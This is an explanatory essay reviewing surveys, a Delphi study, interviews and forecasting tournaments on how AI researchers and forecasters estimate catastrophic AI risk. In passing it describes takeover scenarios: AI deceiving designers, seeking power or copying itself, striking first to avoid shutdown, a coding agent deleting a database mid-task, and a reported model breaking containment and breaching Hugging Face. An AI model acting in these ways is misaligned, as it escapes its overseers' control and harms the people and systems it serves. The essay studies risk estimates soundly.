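In ESPAI, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, a separate team led by Baobao Zhang put the same five options to researchers who had published at the two conferences that ESPAI then covered, and 524 of 2,652 took part. Their median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. Nobody knows why the results differ. The difference is small in absolute terms, but using 2% instead of 5% would cut an estimate of expected deaths by more than half.

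### When the narrower question gets the higher answer

If people's inability to control AI causes their extinction, then advances in AI have caused it too. The reverse does not hold, because a cult that kills everyone with an AI-designed pathogen has perfectly good control of its AI. For any one person, then,

P(catastrophe from inability to control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances).

Respondents saw one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions, and the inequality should have held between them too. It did not hold, because the version about control received higher answers, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19% against 16%. By a rough calculation, random assignment alone would produce a gap in the means this large less than 1% of the time. The version about control also received higher answers in 2022.

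No respondent saw both versions of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But as a group they gave the narrow outcome a higher probability than the broad one that includes it, which cannot be right. The medians exaggerate this inconsistency by making the narrow outcome look twice as likely. People like round numbers, so many answered exactly 5% or exactly 10%. On the broad question 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the narrow one 51% did. That four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

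The most likely explanation is a framing effect. People tend to rate an event as more probable when they can picture how it would happen, and an AI that people cannot control is easier to picture than "future AI advances". Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely people are to lose control of AI, whatever the consequences. The survey's organisers did not test either explanation.

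Comparing the two answers might have shown how much of the danger researchers attribute to loss of control. Subtracting the narrow answer from the broad one should give the part of the risk that comes from other causes, such as misuse and war, but here it gives minus three percentage points. In 2020, Clarke and his colleagues asked directly how the risk divides, and respondents attributed about half of it to misaligned AI. However, the respondents were 75 specialists in AI risk, who are hardly typical of the field.

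Other answers in the 2023 survey give some idea of what AI researchers think of the usual takeover scenario. The survey asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will carry out people's requests to the letter, even when the result is not what they wanted. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

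On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. This seems inconsistent with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something like it, unless respondents thought that other people worry about the wrong things or think the danger is far greater than 5%.

### Did the worried answer more often?

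In January 2024 the 5% figure drew many headlines and then a backlash. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might have been biased toward alarmism. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* had already criticized the 2022 round for its small sample, the vague phrase "disempowerment of the human species" and the lack of a time frame.

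Techdirt had a point about 2022, when the 10% median on the control question came from 162 people. The 2023 survey addressed two of the complaints by collecting four times as many answers to that question and including the new version with a 100-year limit. The wording is still vague. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, though she suspects the share is low.

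Grace's argument about skipped questions is well supported. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version of the extinction question because the survey software gave the rest another version. Some critics had inferred that the rest refused to answer. People answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Grace also calculated that the median would still be 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question.

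This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of those who started the survey finished it. If everyone who dropped out had been less worried than everyone who finished, the true median would be near the 32nd percentile of the published answers, and so probably below 5%. But the 2022 and 2023 medians agree, and hardly anyone dropped out in 2023, so dropouts probably had little effect on the 2022 median.

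The response rate is a more serious problem. Only 15% of the researchers whom the organisers reached in 2023 took part. Grace replies that this is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but it predicts only about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. These figures are correct, and they show that the organisers did their job competently. But the sample can still be biased if the 85% who did not take part hold different opinions.

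Suppose only a quarter of all researchers would put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. For response bias to raise that share to the published 47%, the worried researchers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to respond as everyone else, with response rates of roughly 28% and 11%. No difference the organisers could measure was that large. They looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But industry and academia had the same median, and seniority made little difference to the answers. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and their median for extinction was 10%, so their absence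 would lower the overall result.

However, these traits don't include a person's opinion of AI risk, which might affect the decision to take part. The organisers kept the invitation vague to prevent this, but it included their names and links to earlier rounds. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and the survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and mentions that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation.

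She replies that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and invitations with no logo. Before reminders went out, the response rates were all 8% or 9%. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email.

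She says that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This reasonably answers the charge that the team slanted its results, especially as the anonymised data and all the questions are public. It does not fully answer a milder objection, that people who worry about extinction chose the questions. Another team might not have written three versions of a question about the end of humanity.

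### The people who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of such machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey to spread alarm. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the social impacts a lot or a great deal.

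This mostly rules out the theory that committed safety advocates created the headline number, because the number stays the same without them. It is much weaker evidence against the opposite worry, that people like Dreyfus didn't take part. Someone who thinks all talk about the future of AI is hype may never open the email, and removing enthusiasts from the sample cannot add the missing skeptics. In 2024 Grace provided a link where people who declined could explain why, and 2 of the 12 who used it objected to the likely consequences of such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to settle the question. A better test, which Grace herself proposes, would be to pay some people far more than $50 and see whether the reluctant ones answer differently.

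She defends the survey as a measure of what AI researchers think by pointing to respondents who had barely considered the question. But the more the 5% depends on those respondents, the less useful it is as evidence about the danger itself, since a guess by someone who "can't remember thinking about this" carries little information about whether AI will wipe anyone out. Those who had thought hard gave higher numbers, but they may have thought hard because they were already worried.

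About 1,000 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. Even if all the other researchers the organisers reached, including those who didn't respond, would have answered zero, those 1,000 would still be between 5% and 6% of the total. Grace says that one purpose of the survey was to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that claim is false. The survey cannot establish with much confidence whether a twentieth of the field is worried or half of it, although half seems closer to the truth.

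### Whether "5%" means 5%

Another objection is that people who rarely deal in probabilities write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", and that their real belief might be nearer to one in a million. One experiment gives this some support. Members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of rare events and asked for odds.

Grace finds it hard to see why a person who believes the chance is one in a million would answer 5% when they could answer 0% or 1%. She adds that if 5% means almost nothing, it is unclear what the many people who answered 10%, 20% or 50% meant. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about AI risk gave slightly higher numbers, though they had presumably come across other rare disasters to compare it with.

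These are good replies to the extreme version of the objection. A more modest version is harder to dismiss, that people write 5% when they think something is improbable but are not comfortable ruling it out. They might have written 2% or 8% on another day, and the bunching of answers at round numbers suggests that many respondents were choosing between a few familiar values. A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers asked them to agree or disagree with a statement instead of giving a probability, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In ESPAI, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The two groups are different, and only about 5% of the linguistics researchers took part, but the comparison is consistent with some people writing "5%" for an event they would not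 call plausible if asked in words.

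## Open questions, interviews and risk rankings

An expert's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe does not show how much the danger worries them, even if the figure is exact. Three recent studies collected something other than a single probability from AI specialists: thousands of researchers' written answers about their greatest worry, specialists' ratings of 24 risks, and long interviews about AI that automates AI research.

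### Likelihood and worry

How much a harm worries people depends not only on how likely it is, but also on how near it is, how bad it would be, and whether their own work contributes to it. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance of an AI takeover this century and a 90% chance that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. Asked for her greatest worry, she may well name the videos. A colleague who gives takeover only a 1% chance might name takeover, because nobody could undo it. Someone who saw only their answers would wrongly guess that the colleague thinks takeover is more likely.

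Asking people for their greatest worry also misses whatever they rank second. If a thousand researchers all gave takeover a 5% chance but ranked it second among their worries, none of them would name it. ESPAI's 5% median is therefore compatible with almost any set of answers to an open-ended question.

An advantage of open questions is that respondents mention only what comes to mind. A respondent who is asked directly for the probability of human extinction can give a number without ever having thought about the subject.

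### What 3,718 researchers wrote

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by University College London. The team found 43,325 AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, with 165,226 authors in total. In June and July 2024 it emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, without offering payment. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, compared with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI, which paid respondents.

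The sample is also broader than ESPAI's. It includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations.

Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first tried software that sorts text by topic, found it unhelpful, and read the answers instead. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers. The team refined these and sorted all the answers into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports doing most of the categorising and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

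| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Security | 1.2% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came 16th. The paper concludes that few AI researchers "prioritise" it, which is true of those who answered. Karanam goes further, asking in her title whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answering, "Our survey suggests not".

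The 3.4% figure does not show that researchers were unconcerned about existential risk, because few answers to the open question mentioned harms that most respondents did worry about. When respondents chose possible harms from a list, 65% were concerned about the use of personal data without consent and 59% about cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Yet only 4.0% of answers to the open question mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud, though some answers about malicious use may also have meant crime.

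The categories also make worries about AI escaping human control look rarer than they are. Such worries could fall under five categories: existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, unspecified safety fears, and disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12%, but one answer can fall into several categories, so the true combined share is somewhere between 4% and 12%. Even 12% may overstate worry about takeover, since one answer under alignment was about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it serves our interests. Worries about how people use AI were also split up. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so that group is still at least twice as large.

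However, the result makes it harder to take the ESPAI probabilities at face value. In 2023, 47% of the researchers who answered ESPAI's general question gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the London respondents held similar views, at least three-quarters of those who saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster named something else as their greatest worry. That is possible, but it would be strange. The two samples may differ, since most of the people contacted for each survey didn't respond. Or many people who write 10% on a questionnaire may not believe it firmly enough to worry about it, which is a reason to treat such numbers as rough guesses.

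Respondents' worries also varied with how far they expected AI to advance. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). The survey did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some respondents who called it inevitable may have been thinking of the next century.

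O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. This conclusion has more support, because 87% of them thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, and the most common worries were about people using AI badly. But people can be optimistic about AI and still take the chance of disaster seriously, as many of ESPAI's respondents did. An earlier report on the London survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

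The open question is most useful for showing the range of researchers' concerns, from deskilling to the carbon footprint of data centres, which a survey about extinction would not have recorded. But the 3.4% figure can't be used to calculate the probability of a takeover, or even the share of researchers who think one likely. The researchers also answered before the reasoning models that appeared later in 2024.

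### Ranking 24 risks in three rounds

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries this way. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Some came by invitation or through colleagues, and others nominated themselves.

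The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. This process was closer to a panel discussion than an ordinary questionnaire is, but nobody had to agree on a text, and anonymity made it easier to disagree with famous colleagues.

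For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Everyone then chose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns.

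| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Chosen as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | Outside the top five |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |

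The probabilities are means. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from human misuse, misaligned AI or an accident. Of the 24 risks, "AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest to takeover, because its definition includes systems that deceive people or seek power against their designers' wishes.

Still, 17% is not the experts' probability of a takeover by 2030. One participant gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a larger task. The participant argued that this counts as an AI pursuing its own goal, and that the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem. If such accidents cost $100 billion in total, they would reach the catastrophic level while people remained in charge.

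In their written comments, the experts disagreed in ways that the 17% figure doesn't show. One expected AI models to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own by 2030, which would be enough for a misaligned system to mount sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another thought that many narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal and doing limited damage, were more likely in that period than a single superintelligence. Others denied that AI has goals at all. Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds of feedback, experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

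The numbers are probably too high. Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. One of these risks is that AI works less accurately for some groups of people than for others. This is a real injustice, but a 5% chance that it causes a civilisation-scale disaster within five years is hard to believe. The answer format may be partly responsible. Someone who had no idea and spread 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, and few people like to give any level zero. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts have no record as forecasters and may be more worried than the wider field.

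It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from AI. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post about the study by one of its organisers, the reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause instead of only AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, experts may be attributing existing dangers to AI because it is becoming part of everything. This objection is a good one for cyberattacks and inequality, which existed long before AI, but much weaker for AI pursuing its own goals, which cannot happen without AI.

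MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the 24 probabilities together to get an overall risk, because the categories overlap. An AI that copied itself and attacked a power grid could count under both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. If rival companies had rushed its release, it could also count under competitive dynamics.

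The comparisons between risks are more informative than the percentages. Experts thought ordinary precautions would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals, so they did not regard the danger as hopeless. A single probability of doom would not have shown this. However, the study deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have had different ones in mind, such as new laws or better testing.

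Answers to the top-three question show again that how much experts worry about a risk can differ from how much harm they expect from it. Experts gave competitive dynamics one of the highest severity ratings, but it was not among their five most common concerns. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among the concerns but only 20th by severity. No risk dominated, since only about a quarter of the experts chose even the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks. If they had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them.

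Expert opinion may have changed since the final round. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The experts had given their ratings eight months earlier, and we don't know whether the incident would have changed them.

### Interviews about automated AI research

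A rating of "competitive dynamics" or "dangerous capabilities" leaves out the steps that a person thinks would lead to disaster, but an interviewer can ask about them. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, who has also surveyed AI experts about why they disagree, interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports the results.

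Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Under the definition Field gave them, an intelligence explosion eventually continues without any human help.

Participants largely agreed that AI would first help researchers write code, then handle parts of a project, and eventually run whole research projects. Most thought AI could improve itself recursively, and only two clearly dismissed the idea, but 16 of the transcripts contain doubts that this would lead to explosive growth.

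People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants mentioned computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews, and five mentioned a shortage of suitable data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. A PhD student pointed out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will transform a field, so it is difficult to train a machine to find one. A researcher at one of the companies thought the crucial ability was judging one's own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. This researcher expected that human time would stop limiting progress once models did this well enough.

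Each side had an explanation for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen AI overcome its supposed limits. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Participants also said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. If that is the main reason for the divide, the companies' optimism is weak evidence about AI, but if the main reason is experience with unreleased systems, it reflects information that outsiders don't have. Field spoke to each person only once, so we can't tell from the interviews which reason matters more. Finding out would require questioning the same researchers before and after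 they changed jobs.

Of the 25 participants, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner or grow larger. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. This is close to passive loss of control, which does not require AI to rebel. Six worried about one company or country gaining a permanent lead.

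That 20 of the 25 participants held this view does not mean that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had published on self-improving AI, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Participants had also spent much of an hour discussing the risk before they judged how serious it was. In the London survey, where respondents chose their own topics, only 1.6% of answers were about the speed of AI's development.

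The counts are also less exact than they look. Field identified the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions on several questions. In the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants expect companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer do. The two figures may come from slightly different questions, but the difference matters because outsiders would find it harder to notice an intelligence explosion that began with unreleased systems.

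The interviews are much more useful for learning people's reasons and what evidence would change their minds. In 22 of them, participants discussed milestones or observations of this kind. One participant relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The participant assumed that this length doubles every four months and that AI would reach 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings. Five doublings take 20 months, so AI would reach this milestone in spring 2027, which makes the prediction testable.

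Field's list of questions did not include one about the probability of an intelligence explosion or a takeover. Two participants could therefore both call automated research an urgent risk even if one put the chance of a takeover at 2% and the other at 60%.

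## Forecasting tournaments and structured debate

Unlike the people Field interviewed, participants in a forecasting tournament are asked for probabilities as well as reasons. They defend their estimates to people who disagree, and can win money for forecasting and arguing well.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers were to kill a large part or all of humanity, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says that people who debate policy on these dangers rely on estimates they rarely state. He and his colleagues wanted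 to record such estimates, though he accepts that both the superforecasters and the experts might be wrong.

The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Only about 30 of the 80 count as AI experts in the results. According to figures Vasco Grilo quotes in a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. This matters for interpreting their answers because concern about AI risk is common in the movement. The organisers had advertised on the movement's forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

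The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams, and finally showed each team the arguments of another. Each team summarised its members' reasons for high and low forecasts, and participants could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The participants wrote more than five million words.

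### How to reward a forecast about 2100

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, the organisers wait until the outcome is known and then reward the forecasters who gave the most accurate probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this method works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Few people would work hard in 2022 for a prize in 2100, and nobody could award a prize after human extinction.

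For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and was scored on those predictions. Suppose Dana puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 10%, but predicts that the typical superforecaster will answer 0.4% and the typical expert 3%. Both predictions are almost exactly right, so she gets an excellent score, and her own 10% doesn't affect it.

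The method rewards accuracy about the future only indirectly. To predict what careful people will conclude, Dana has to weigh the evidence as they would, including arguments she rejects, which may improve her own forecast. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, whoever predicts that mistake scores best. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who score well under this method also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows whether that holds for events decades away.

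The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts were much less worried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares how likely the best and worst fifths of each group thought human extinction from any cause was by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put it at 0.4% and the worst at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

This could be because people often assume that others think as they do, rather than because people who understand both sides worry less. The typical superforecaster gave a low number, so anyone else who gave a low number could predict it without understanding anybody's argument. This explanation fits Hadshar's account, in which superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The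 two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament's AI questions used two thresholds. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts:

| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
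| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The ratio is far larger for earlier dates, reaching 200 for extinction by 2030. So the two groups disagreed about when AI might become deadly as well as whether it would.

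The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously despite giving it low probabilities. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

According to the teams' summaries, people with low forecasts thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to spend effort hunting down millions of people in remote places. It might look for resources in space instead. People with higher forecasts replied that an AI might strike first to avoid being shut down, or change the environment to suit itself until people could not live in it. Humanity could also be collateral damage in a fight between several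 AIs.

A survey after the tournament tested how much of the gap came from different expectations about AI's abilities. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or change the world as profoundly.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
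|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the top row differ from the earlier ones because not everyone answered the later survey. Assuming that AGI would arrive reduced the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates from about nine to six, so doubts about its arrival explain only a modest part of the gap. Extending the forecast by another century as well reduced the ratio to little more than two.

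### Why the argument changed so little

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two groups' views closer. But according to Morris, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions where they had disagreed most, including extinction from AI. They disagreed less about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

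Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners, who would adjust their beliefs as they learned from one another. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme answers only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is some evidence that the believers misjudged other people, but it does not show that they misjudged AI. The same bias could have affected the superforecasters, who also barely changed their beliefs and whose forecasts for 2100 will be tested no sooner.

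Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that the debate had been too shallow. He wrote that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough for even a smart person to absorb them. One participant similarly complained that comments and chat messages declined as the tournament went on, and another said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

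The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records don't settle which group to believe, either.

### 5%, or 1 in 15 million

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from outside the tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, close to the experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

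A follow-up put the question to people from the same sample differently. They first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Then they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for human extinction was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction had fallen by a factor of

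15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000,

a figure that Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, uses as a warning about how questions can bias answers.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", so someone expressing the same level of concern in odds would choose a smaller probability. But that can hardly explain a factor of 750,000. The examples probably had a larger effect. The median answer is close to the example odds of a newborn becoming president, so many respondents may have judged extinction to be about that unlikely and taken their number from the list. Researchers could test this by giving one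 group the same examples as percentages and another group the odds format with no examples.

Both answers are doubtful measures of what respondents believe. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction is hard to defend, because the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from causes unrelated to people, which exclude nuclear war and AI, at 0.0043%. That is about 1 in 23,000, or some 650 times higher. As already noted for ESPAI, people thinking on a scale of 0 to 100 may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Most respondents probably had no number in mind until they had to enter one on the form.

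Their estimates of AI's share of the danger varied much less. The median for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they used odds. Such a survey is therefore more informative about which dangers the public considers most serious than about how serious the public thinks they are.

The experiment tested only members of the public, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, and they gave a tiny number even as a percentage, 0.0001% (one in a million) for extinction by 2030. Many of the experts had formed an opinion on AI risk before they were asked for a forecast. But even a far smaller effect would matter, because if the odds format lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only ten, their estimate would fall below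 the superforecasters'.

Connacher Murphy, a researcher at the institute, replied to Bouchard that the experiment shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than a general effect of wording. The distinction is fair, so the experiment is no reason to dismiss forecasts of things that people consider fairly likely, such as further progress in AI, but it still casts doubt on forecasts of extinction. Morris notes that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero in most situations but exaggerate them when asked to think about them, so asking may itself raise their estimates.

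### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether a longer and better debate would have worked. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the result. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Since the organisers chose people for their opinions, the results don't show how common either opinion is.

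In this kind of exercise, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's positions. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

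The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, every sceptic gave a lower forecast than every member of the concerned group. The concerned group's median fell, but little of this was due to the sceptics. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

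Adversarial collaborations change minds more often in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. However, scientists can often run an experiment to see whose prediction fails, while no experiment in spring 2023 could show what AI would do by 2100.

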